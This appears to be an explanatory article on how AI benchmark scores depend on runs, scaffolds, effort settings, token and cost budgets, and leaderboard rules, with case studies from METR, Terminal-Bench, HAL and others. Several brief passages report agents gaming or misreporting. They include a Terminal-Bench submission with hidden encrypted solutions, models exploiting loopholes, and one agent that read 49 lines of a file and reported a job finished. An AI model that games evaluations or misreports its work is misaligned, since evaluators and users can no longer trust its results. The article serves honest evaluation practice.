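Reporting the best of several runs inflates a score in the same way as reporting the best of several equally good prompts. If the scores of repeated runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of m runs will on average exceed the true mean by

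- 0.56σ for two runs
- 1.16σ for five runs
- 1.54σ for ten runs

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer who reports the best of ten runs gains about 3 points over an equally good competitor who reports a single run. The average of all ten runs would avoid this bias and be more precise.

Readers often can't tell which of these a developer has reported. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources, including research papers, company reports and leaderboards, for the benchmarks they studied. Of these sources, 34 omitted the number of independent runs per task, and 28 omitted the number of submissions allowed per run.

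Tuning a scaffold to the test set can raise a score more when the set is small. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' time horizons grew during 2025. If a developer adjusted a scaffold until it solved three more of these tasks, the success rate in that range would rise by about 21 percentage points. METR uses a small set of development tasks, separate from the test set, to choose its scaffold and fix spurious failures.

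## What to hold equal when models are compared

When one model beats another on a benchmark, the difference may come from the models or from how the testers ran them, so testers try to hold the conditions equal. They can match the prompt and scaffold, the number of tokens, the effort setting, the cost or the time, but rarely all of these at once, because two models that use the same number of tokens usually differ in cost and speed. Some testers instead try to find the settings under which each model performs best, and which model wins can depend on the approach they choose.

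### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

*Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced that Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's new Gemini models, had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on that benchmark. The experts' score was 89.8%. On its product page, Google put the 90.0% next to 86.4% for GPT-4 and noted that the prompting techniques differed.

GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five worked examples and one answer per question. Google sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question for Gemini Ultra. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Google's Gemini Team, gives results for both models under both protocols and two others.

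| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Single most probable answer, in Google's own test | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 reasoning chains | 85.0% | About 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 reasoning chains with a routing rule | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra by 2.7 |

The routing rule takes the most common answer if enough of the 32 chains agree on it. Otherwise it uses the model's most probable answer without written reasoning, on the assumption that a model's reasoning on a question is probably unreliable when its chains contradict each other. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using validation questions. The rule raised Ultra's 32-chain score by 5 points and GPT-4's by almost nothing.

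The mismatch on the product page exaggerated Ultra's lead from 2.7 points to 3.6. The routing rule mattered much more, because Ultra led only when Google used the rule. Ultra could therefore reach the higher score, but someone who asked each model a question once would have done at least as well with GPT-4.

Even the first claim is uncertain. Google's researchers developed the rule on their own model, and a similar effort on GPT-4 might have found something that helped it more. GPT-4's score for a single answer also differed by 2.2 points between the first two rows, nearly as much as the gap between the models in the last row.

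### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

Giving every model the same prompt and scaffold makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. McFadyen and colleagues did this in their main experiment, but they point out that comparable conditions do not guarantee full elicitation.

A tester who runs every model in the same scaffold can also favour one company's models without intending to. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct.

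Using the best scaffold for each model avoids this and is closer to what a skilled user would do. But the result then depends on how hard the testers searched for each scaffold. If a company spends a month tuning a scaffold for its own model and an afternoon on one for a rival's, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning. The number of scaffolds tried also matters, because each additional one gives a model another chance at a high score by luck.

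A fair comparison gives every model the same number of scaffolds and the same amount of tuning on practice tasks, then tests each model with its best scaffold on new tasks. This gets expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs and left out Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because that evaluation would have cost about $20,000.

### Equal tokens or equal effort settings

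Token counts do not change when a provider cuts its prices or its servers are busy, so another tester can repeat a comparison at equal tokens years later. But the amount of text in a token varies, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer turns a document into 1,000 tokens and another turns it into 1,300, a model using the first can read 30% more text with the same number of tokens. A large model also usually does more computation per token than a small one, so two models given equal tokens can use very different amounts of computation.

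Matching the effort setting is easier still, and it reflects a choice that users make. However, the labels are not comparable between companies. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used "high" to mean 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI does not publish the number for its own. McFadyen and colleagues set Anthropic's models to "xhigh" and OpenAI's to "high", with the same limit on reasoning tokens per call for both.

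Raising a model's effort setting does not always improve its accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the higher setting gave the same accuracy or a lower one. When two models are both set to "high", one may therefore be at its best while the other would do better at a lower setting.

### Equal money or equal time

Someone choosing a model for a product cares about cost, and the dollar figure reflects the price per token, the tokenizer and the amount of reasoning. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers and buyers need different comparisons. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works should avoid dollar costs, because prices change and large providers can charge less thanks to their scale. A buyer needs the actual price, and substitutes for it can mislead.

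The company Mistral published a chart that used active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token, as a stand-in for cost. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B appeared to cost about the same on that chart, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral as for Llama 2 13B.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* shows how much a comparison can depend on whether cost is measured in tokens or dollars. It plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the models with the best accuracy for a given budget. Claude Opus 4.1 was on this frontier in three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10.

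Rankings based on dollar cost can go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release, which moved its results on charts of performance against cost although the model's ability had not changed. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts along with the cost, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Giving models equal time makes sense when someone is waiting for the answer, but time is hard to measure fairly. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team ran hundreds of tasks in parallel, which can trigger providers' rate limits, so they considered their timings a poor guide to ordinary use.

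Comparing models at equal time also favors parallel agents. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI's Noam Brown (2026) notes that parallel methods shorten the wait but use computation less efficiently than one long chain of thought. If ten agents work side by side for an hour, the user waits one hour but pays for ten times as much computation as a single agent would use. At equal tokens, each of the ten would get a tenth of the single agent's budget. Equal time suits an urgent job, while equal tokens suits a test of whether teamwork itself helps.

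### GPT-5.5 and scores plotted against compute

Brown argued in the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks hide important trends, because performance increasingly depends on how much computation a model uses. Brown proposed publishing a curve of performance against compute for each model.

Brown's lecture slides include GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and promoted for messy, multi-part tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). A single score can make a new model look only slightly better than its predecessor even when the new model performs much better with the same number of tokens.

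Comparing models at different token budgets can understate how much a new model has improved. Suppose an old model scores 80% with 100,000 tokens per task and a new one scores 82% with 40,000. The reported gain is 2 points, but if the old model would score only 70% with 40,000 tokens, the gain at equal tokens is 12 points.

At equal cost, the gain may be smaller still. SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, so a comparison at equal tokens would favor GPT-5.5 more than one at equal cost. If the new model in the example also costs twice as much per token, its 40,000 tokens cost as much as 80,000 from the old one. On a straight line between the old model's two scores, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, the old model would score about 77.6% with 80,000 tokens, which makes the gain at equal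 cost 4.4 points.

Testers who plot a curve still have to choose its horizontal axis, and so what to hold equal. But the curve lets readers compare the models at whatever budget they care about, including budgets the testers would not have chosen for a single score. McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range.

### When the curves cross

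Suppose testers run two models, A and B, each at two different budgets per attempt. The table gives their success rates and the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

| | $1 per attempt | $10 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A's success rate | 60% | 62% |
| B's success rate | 45% | 75% |
| A's cost per success | $1.67 | $16.13 |
| B's cost per success | $2.22 | $13.33 |

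The simplest comparison is the score at fixed spending. A leads by 15 points at $1, and B leads by 13 points at $10. If both scores rise in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the lines cross where

60 + 2·log₁₀(x) = 45 + 30·log₁₀(x),

which gives x = $3.43. A tester who fixed the budget at $1 would report that A is much better, and one who fixed it at $10 would report the opposite.

Another option is to compare the spending needed to reach a fixed score. A reaches 60% for $1, while B needs about $3.16. At 62%, B is cheaper, costing $3.69 compared with $10 for A. B reaches 70% for about $6.80, but A doesn't reach that score in the tested range. Extending A's line would give a cost of $100,000, which is too far outside the data to trust.

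METR notes that this measure is finite only for models that can reach the target score. It works well for tracking how cheap an existing ability has become, and it would be enough if each new model only did the same work for a fixed fraction of the old cost. But newer models also reach scores that older ones might not reach however much was spent, and a measure based on an easy target misses that improvement.

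A has the lowest cost per success in the table, $1.67 at the small budget. Dividing cost by the success rate makes sense if the user can keep trying until an attempt works. With a 60% chance each time, A needs 1/0.6 = 1.67 attempts on average. This assumes the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success.

The first assumption often fails. If A solves the same 60 of 100 tasks on every attempt, retrying will not complete the other 40. A's average cost per success is still $1.67, but that figure does not apply to those 40 tasks. B's larger budget may be the only way to solve some of them. Raising B's budget from $1 to $10 costs an extra $900 per 100 tasks and gains 30 successes, or $30 per additional success. The same increase for A gains only two, at $450 each.

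The better choice depends on what a success is worth. If it is worth V dollars, a single attempt nets an average of 0.60V − 1 dollars with A, at $1 per attempt, and 0.75V − 10 dollars with B, at $10. The two are equal at V = 60, so A is the better choice for a routine task worth $5 and B for a repair worth $500.

A user who can detect failures may do better by combining the models. If A runs on every task for $1 and B runs on the 40% that A fails, the average cost is $5 per task. The combination solves at least 75% of the tasks, because it solves everything B would solve alone, and it solves 90% if the two models' failures are unrelated. Knowing how their failures overlap is then more useful to the user than knowing which model ranks higher.

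### Choosing a budget from the cost per success

A cost per success can be too high because the tester let hopeless runs continue for too long. In their joint work on hacking tasks, AISI and Irregular therefore calculated it at a range of budgets, dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult challenges, the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. With a very small budget, hardly any attempt succeeds, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lowers the cost per success by giving the agent time to finish. Eventually the cost rises again, because the extra money mostly prolongs runs in which the agent has made a fatal mistake or is stuck.

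AISI and Irregular suggest using the lowest point of the curve to choose a budget, so that testers can measure capability without overspending. This works well for a single task with a sharp threshold. If an agent almost never succeeds below 5 million tokens and usually succeeds just above that, the lowest point will come soon after the threshold, where extra tokens stop helping.

It works less well for a set of tasks that vary widely in size. In AISI's illustration, a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, with equal gains for every doubling. If tokens cost 20 cents per million and every run uses its whole budget, each run costs 40 cents at the smaller budget and $10 at the larger one.

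| Budget per run | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | About 0% | $0.20 | No successes |
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8.00 |
| 3 million | 8% | $0.60 | $7.36 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2.00 | $11.43 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10.00 | $33.33 |

The cheapest successes come at about 3 million tokens. A tester who stopped there would miss nearly three quarters of the successes that appear by 50 million. This follows from the shape of the curve. If the success rate rises by b points per doubling, the cost per success is lowest when the success rate is

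b / ln(2) ≈ 1.44·b,

however far the curve continues to rise afterwards. With b = 5.4 points, that is a success rate of only about 8%.

The lowest point is therefore a good estimate of the cost per success for someone who wants successes of any kind, such as an attacker who has many possible targets and doesn't care which attack succeeds. It is a poor place to stop when testing for the hardest task the model can do.

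### Giving people and agents the same budget

Instead of comparing two models directly, testers can compare each with people. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the amount of money at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human's, it is the largest x for which

s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

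At budgets below the horizon, an agent typically achieves more than people do with the same money because it finds the easy improvements quickly. At larger budgets, it runs out of ideas and people achieve more. Unlike a score at a single budget, the horizon reflects how fast the agent's progress slows.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

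METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model use the code and discussions to estimate the hours behind every contribution. It scaled these estimates up to match the contestants' own and settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

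Six models then worked on the contest's 78th record, a training run of about 85 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its tokens and the processors for its experiments. METR reran their solutions many times afterwards, because a run that is fast by chance can be mistaken for progress.

The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.8, this means that a human expert would have been the better choice only for someone with more than $3,300 to spend on the contest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared in the reruns. METR concluded that agents working alone had little effect on progress in the contest up to that point, but it did not measure how much they help people who work with them.

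The dollar figures are rough. They change a great deal with the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the models rank in roughly the same order in all three cases, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first. Each model had only one long run, so either model's lead could also be due to chance. The difference between these two and the models that made no progress is much more convincing.

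Even here, the costs were not counted in quite the same way, because experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, while the human figure covers only labour. Adding processor costs would probably change the human figure little. The two contestants spent roughly $3,000 to $4,000 each on processors for about 25 records between them, or some $280 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour for a typical record. But METR's set-up gave each agent continuous access to 32 processors, which the agent probably used wastefully. METR expects that a cheaper set-up would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress had mostly levelled off.

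The agents' work also differed from people's in quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted contributions that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest was too closely fitted to the contest's exact target to be useful elsewhere. Giving people and agents equal budgets is not enough if agents get credit for work that would be rejected from people.

The measure will stop working if agents become better than people at every budget, because the curves will no longer cross. In that case, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching the same score, which still gives a meaningful ratio.

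### Why testers want different limits

Testers who want to know the most a model can do have good reason to spend heavily and adapt the protocol to each model. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high spending show what a well-funded group could achieve, while results at low spending show what people with fewer resources could. Brown adds that high spending shows early what will later be cheap, and suggests that an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That would be a ten-thousandfold fall, whereas o3's price fell fivefold, so the example is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

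Kapoor and colleagues want cost limits for a scientific reason as well as a practical one. They tested three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The agents used elaborate methods, such as searching through alternative solutions or having the model reflect on its mistakes. The researchers compared them with a much simpler strategy, which asked the model again, up to five times, if its code failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time.

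The simple strategy was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. Two of the agents cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times more. Without a cost comparison, researchers could easily have credited planning or reflection with gains that came only from trying again. The problems were short and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, elaborate methods may still help on harder work. But there too, a new scaffold that uses ten times the tokens should have to beat the old one given the same number of tokens.

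Such a comparison should also include the cost of tuning. In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues searched for shorter prompts that kept the same accuracy on questions requiring several documents. These prompts cut the running cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama 3 70B. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks, so someone with only 100 questions would lose money on it.

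Testers may also set a low token cap for a different reason, to keep a test hard enough to distinguish between models. Suppose two models score 99% and 98% on 100 tasks with unlimited tokens. The difference is one task and could easily be chance. If a cap lowers their scores to 80% and 60%, the difference is 20 tasks, which is much less likely to be chance. Keeping the same cap for years also lets testers compare new models with old results without rerunning the old models, some of which may no longer be available.

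AISI caps tokens on its narrower hacking tasks for these reasons, and it states the cap when it reports the result. It says that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Readers who see the limit are less likely to mistake this for the most the model can do.

A cap has the disadvantage of changing what the test measures. Without one, a high score shows that a model can solve the tasks, but under a tight cap it also shows that the model can solve them with few tokens. A model that works slowly but can handle harder problems may therefore rank below a quicker, less capable one, which would mislead anyone worried about what the models could do. Running at least some tasks without the cap would reveal such a reversal.

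A token cap also stops distinguishing between models once they can solve every task within it. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. AISI could lower the cap further, but the test would then measure token efficiency even more and ability even less. It is developing harder tests instead.

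## How benchmarks and leaderboards set their rules

A public leaderboard compares models released months apart, and companies that want to come first often run the tests themselves. The organisers therefore have to decide in advance which settings everyone must share, and four well-known leaderboards have quite different rules. ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles and, in its third version, unfamiliar games. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work. HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covers nine agent benchmarks, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into one index.

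| Leaderboard | Same for everyone | Can differ | Shown with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Tasks, $10,000 spending cap, no extra tools by default | Reasoning level | Cost per task, reasoning level, scaffold |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks, time limits, computer resources, minimum number of attempts | Scaffold, effort | Scaffold, effort, margin of error, cost |
| HAL | Tasks, way of counting costs | Scaffold, effort | Scaffold, effort, cost |
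| Artificial Analysis | Prompts, turn caps, number of attempts | Effort, output limit | Effort, cost, tokens and time per task |

### ARC-AGI: score against cost

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the tests for ARC-AGI's official results itself. According to its *ARC Prize Verified*, on the first two versions of ARC-AGI a model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, with no scaffold and no tools. Web search is off because it could leak the hidden tasks.

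The games in ARC-AGI-3 take many moves, so a model needs a way to keep track of them. The foundation uses two scaffolds and reports their results separately. The Standard scaffold is the same minimal software for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own features, such as compaction or keeping the model's reasoning from one request to the next. By publishing both results, the foundation doesn't have to choose between a common scaffold and the one that suits each model best.

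ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task, based on retail prices, and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. Readers can see whether a higher score came from a better model or from a higher reasoning level of the same model.

People who build their own scaffolds submit to a separate community leaderboard. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that most of its scores are self-reported results on public tasks. The foundation occasionally verifies an exceptional system. The system's code must be open source, start with one click, finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. Its scores on public and hidden tasks must also agree to within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. This catches systems that only work on the public tasks, but a 15-point gap still allows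 a fair amount of tuning to those tasks.

Official scores come from a single run, so a small lead could easily be due to luck. The spending cap can keep an expensive model's highest reasoning level from being listed, and any task without an answer counts as wrong. Commercial models qualify only if their provider earns more than $10 million a month. The foundation argues that a company with many customers is under pressure to make models that work beyond the benchmark. However, the rule excludes smaller companies with good models.

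### Terminal-Bench: equal time, any scaffold

Terminal-Bench lets entrants use any scaffold but sets a time limit for each task. The organisers had to enforce these limits after OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the best score in September 2025, from an agent called OB-1. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, although the limit for most was five. That lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on three and left two unchanged. The organisers withheld the score until the company reran the agent with the correct limits, and the agent then ranked first again.

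The rerun is poor evidence that the extra time made no difference. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* lists a later case in which OB-1's software contained encrypted solutions, and the company apologised. Another company had uploaded the tests with its agent, which it said was an accident. The organisers now remove the whole entry if the submitter cheated, and give a zero for the attempt if the model exploited a loophole.

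*Submit to a leaderboard*, from the documentation for Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, gives the rules for version 2.1 of the benchmark. Entrants must make at least five attempts per task, leave the time limits and computer resources unchanged, and name the agent and the model. A language model reviews the trajectories before an organiser approves the entry.

Terminal-Bench's time limits have become much looser. For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the benchmark adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than they need, then choosing a limit that doesn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the best models rarely or never reach. However, models can use very different numbers of tokens within the same time limit. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus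 5. With five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, that is about 65 million tokens per attempt for Sonnet and 20 million for Opus.

Sonnet 5 also hit its output token limit. The organisers think a setting that allows longer responses might have helped, but they had not turned it on.

Costs on the leaderboard vary even more than token use. The top two entries for Terminal-Bench 2.1 scored 83.8% and 83.1%, each with a margin of error of just over 1 point. The first cost $553 to run and the second $2,059.

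Terminal-Bench's tasks change too, so the organisers number each version by what testers must redo to keep scores comparable. A change in the first number means running the agents again, a change in the second means regrading the saved work, and a change in the third requires neither. By November 2026, the organisers were telling users to run version 4.1.0, so scores from 4.0 need regrading before they can be compared with new ones.

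### HAL: what a shared scaffold can miss

HAL's software can run almost any agent without changes to the agent's code, and it records what the agent costs to run. Princeton University's *About HAL* asks what it means for an agent to be 1% more accurate if it costs ten times as much. On HAL's leaderboard for SciCode, a scientific programming test, o3 with tools scored 9.2% at a cost of $111.11, while o4-mini without tools got the same score for $1.74.

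HAL runs many models in the same few scaffolds, which can badly underrate some of them. On CORE-Bench Hard, another scientific programming test, no model scored above 51.1% in HAL's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Princeton University's *HAL* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 77.8% in Claude Code. That score rose to 95.5% after people corrected the automatic grader's mistakes, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

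In this case the scaffold added at least 27 points and the corrected grading another 18. The corrected 95.5% isn't comparable with the other top entries, which still show only automatic scores and may also have had correct answers marked wrong.

The HAL team has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard so it can work on measuring reliability. The leaderboard is still a useful record of how scaffolds and costs affect results, but a poor guide to which model is best now.

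### Artificial Analysis: one tester for everything

Artificial Analysis controls more of the test than the other three. It says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that all models get the same prompts and conditions, without worked examples. Models that don't reason before answering can write up to 16,384 tokens, while reasoning models get the maximum their developer allows. On long office projects, agents work in the firm's own scaffold, Stirrup, for up to 500 turns and without internet access. On a test of business software, the limit is 50 turns.

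A model can appear at several effort levels, and each entry's label gives the level. The label can also show that an entry combines two models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the leading entry as Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback", with a score of 60. Opus 4.8 alone, at maximum effort, scored 56.

The firm calculates costs from the token counts that providers report and from ongoing measurements of how often their caches supply repeated text, because one test run may not be typical. It estimates the time per task by dividing the output tokens by the model's speed, which leaves out the potentially long time an agent spends waiting for its commands to finish.

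The average cost per task can also mislead. In June, Artificial Analysis calculated it by dividing the cost of the whole index by the number of tasks. The current index has 5,156 tasks, of which 3,000 are short factual questions and only 91 are long office projects. A company that wants an agent for long projects should look instead at the cost on a single benchmark, which Artificial Analysis also publishes.

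A common scaffold carries the same risk here as on HAL. Scores on the office projects also depend partly on judgments by language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Using judges from three companies reduces the advantage each company's models get if a judge favors its own family, but models from other companies have no judge from their own family. Each model attempts the office projects only once, although they make up 15% of the index. Terminal-Bench has a smaller weight, but models attempt each of its tasks three times.

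### METR: the same procedure, different settings

METR's time horizons are not a contest that developers can enter. METR chooses which models to test and what scaffold each one gets, and tries to treat them equally by following the same steps:

1. It sets up access to the model and finds out how it behaves. For an open model, that includes finding a provider that runs it correctly and won't keep METR's private tasks.
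2. It tries scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex on a small set of development tasks, picks one, and fixes spurious failures.
3. It runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with limits on tokens and time.
4. It looks for cheating, rescores runs where necessary and checks whether the token budget was large enough before it fits the horizon.

The separate development tasks keep METR from overstating a score by tuning to the test. Checking the budget afterwards helps catch scores that are too low because a limit that seemed high enough on the development tasks cut off the long tasks.

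Six attempts per task are enough for a result that pools many tasks, but not for judging a single task. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all six about 12% of the time.

This procedure leaves more to judgement than a leaderboard's rules do. A scaffold can win on a few development tasks by luck, and someone has to decide when to stop tuning. METR also lacks the capacity to test every model. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

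### When the agent knows its budget

An agent that knows its limit can plan for it, for example by saving a rough but complete answer first and improving it afterwards. Otherwise, it may leave saving to the end and lose everything when the tester stops the run, so its score depends on whether its usual pace happens to fit the limit. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has given agents their time limit, and the prompt for Artificial Analysis's office projects includes the 500-step limit.

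*Agent in a Bottle*, from October 2026, makes managing a budget part of the test. Agents must label millions of items, such as product listings, within ten hours and 5 million weighted tokens. Labeling each item with a separate Opus 5 query would cost about $17,000 on one of the three tasks, so agents have to build something cheaper, such as a program or a small trained model. They can check their remaining time and tokens at any time, and the instructions include a warning that the run stops when either runs out.

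Ten models each attempted three tasks twice, for 60 runs in all. The token limit stopped 21 runs, eight of them before they had produced an answer file, and no run reached the time limit. Four of those eight were by GPT-5.6 Sol, which made only six runs. In one of the four, it wrote that it should watch the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of items through paid calls, and ran out of budget soon afterwards.

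The researchers then repeated the 21 runs without the cutoff. Opus 5's average score at recognising AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. A low score in one of its two original runs explains most of the rise. The other run had scored 0.925, so this one must have scored about 0.50, the same as an empty file. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on extracting product details more than doubled, from 0.18 to 0.39.

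The limit was not the main problem for most agents. In 48 of the 60 runs, the agent did clearly worse than the same model answering items one at a time, and removing the limit only reduced that number to 47. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, once read the first 49 lines of a file, treated them as the whole file, and reported the job finished with 99% of its tokens left.

Every agent was told its limits, even in the reruns, so the study can't show how much worse an uninformed agent would have done. But some very capable models budgeted poorly even when told. A score under a known limit therefore measures budgeting as well as skill at the task, which is misleading unless users will also set limits.

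### Reading a developer's release table

When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's scores with those of rival models. The company picks the benchmarks and its own model's settings, and it can either test the rival models itself or copy their scores from elsewhere. Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 showed how mismatched prompting could enlarge a lead. With current models, the details to check are the effort level and the scaffold.

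Terminal-Bench's July 2026 announcement of version 3.0 compares six models' scores on versions 2.1 and 3.0 but doesn't give the models' effort levels. The 2.1 leaderboard lists them, and each 2.1 score in the announcement matches exactly one entry there.

| Model | Scaffold on 3.0 | Effort on 2.1 | Score on 2.1 | Score on 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | Extra high | 83.8% | 33.8% |
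| Grok 4.5 | Cursor CLI | High | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | High | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | Maximum | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | Maximum | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | High | 74.6% | 14.6% |

On version 2.1, Opus 4.8 scores half a point higher than GPT-5.6 Terra, a difference well within the margin of error. But Terra ran at maximum effort and Opus at high, although Opus also has a maximum setting. Running Opus at maximum might have widened its lead or, because more thinking sometimes lowers scores, reversed it. A company could copy both scores accurately into its release table, and readers would have no way of knowing that the settings differed.

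The scaffolds also differ. Claude and GPT models ran in their own developers' products, as they would for many customers. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that scored 5.1% on version 3.0, ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic tuned for its own models. This mismatch could explain some of GLM 5.2's deficit, though probably not most of it.

The benchmark version also affects how large an improvement looks. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 12.7 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0. Shaw (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, recommends that developers cite the exact version on a model's information page and point to the matching leaderboard.

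Tables that republish results from elsewhere need the same care. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists each model only with its best-scoring scaffold, which favours models that many people have entered. Epoch AI also notes that some agent products set or adjust the reasoning effort themselves, so even a careful tester may be unable to find out what level was used.

A table can also hide good practice. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which was the average of 25 trials at maximum effort. Someone who sees only "80.8%" can't tell whether it is an average or the best of several runs.

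### Research papers and the models they test

Another problem is that many academic papers test old or weak models. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts of 112,303 records, and it kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They measured what papers disclose about their tests using the 4,766 whose full text they could retrieve.

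To measure how far behind the tested models were, they used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper,

gap = index of the best model available on the test date − index of the best model the paper tested.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an index of 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. The audit's abstract gives a median gap of 10.85 points. In the September 2026 revision, the median is 10.45 over the 12,668 papers whose models have a score.

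That figure depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the full texts give a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among papers that do give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because those papers come from more careful researchers who also use better models. But many of the tests in the other papers may have taken place earlier than assumed, when the best available model was weaker, which would make their true gap smaller.

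The 10-point figure is therefore a better measure of how outdated a result is around the time it appears than of how poor a model the researchers chose. A doctor reading the paper cares about how outdated the result is. Some of the gap also depends on which model "ChatGPT" refers to in papers that don't name a version. The main analysis assumes it is GPT-3.5 Turbo, and inferring the model from the date instead lowers the median to 9.01.

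The index covers only the choice of model, so weak elicitation adds to the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses could compound. If nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance, together they preserve 63%, and at 90% each they preserve 39%. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that one setting can make up for another, as when longer reasoning replaces an elaborate scaffold.

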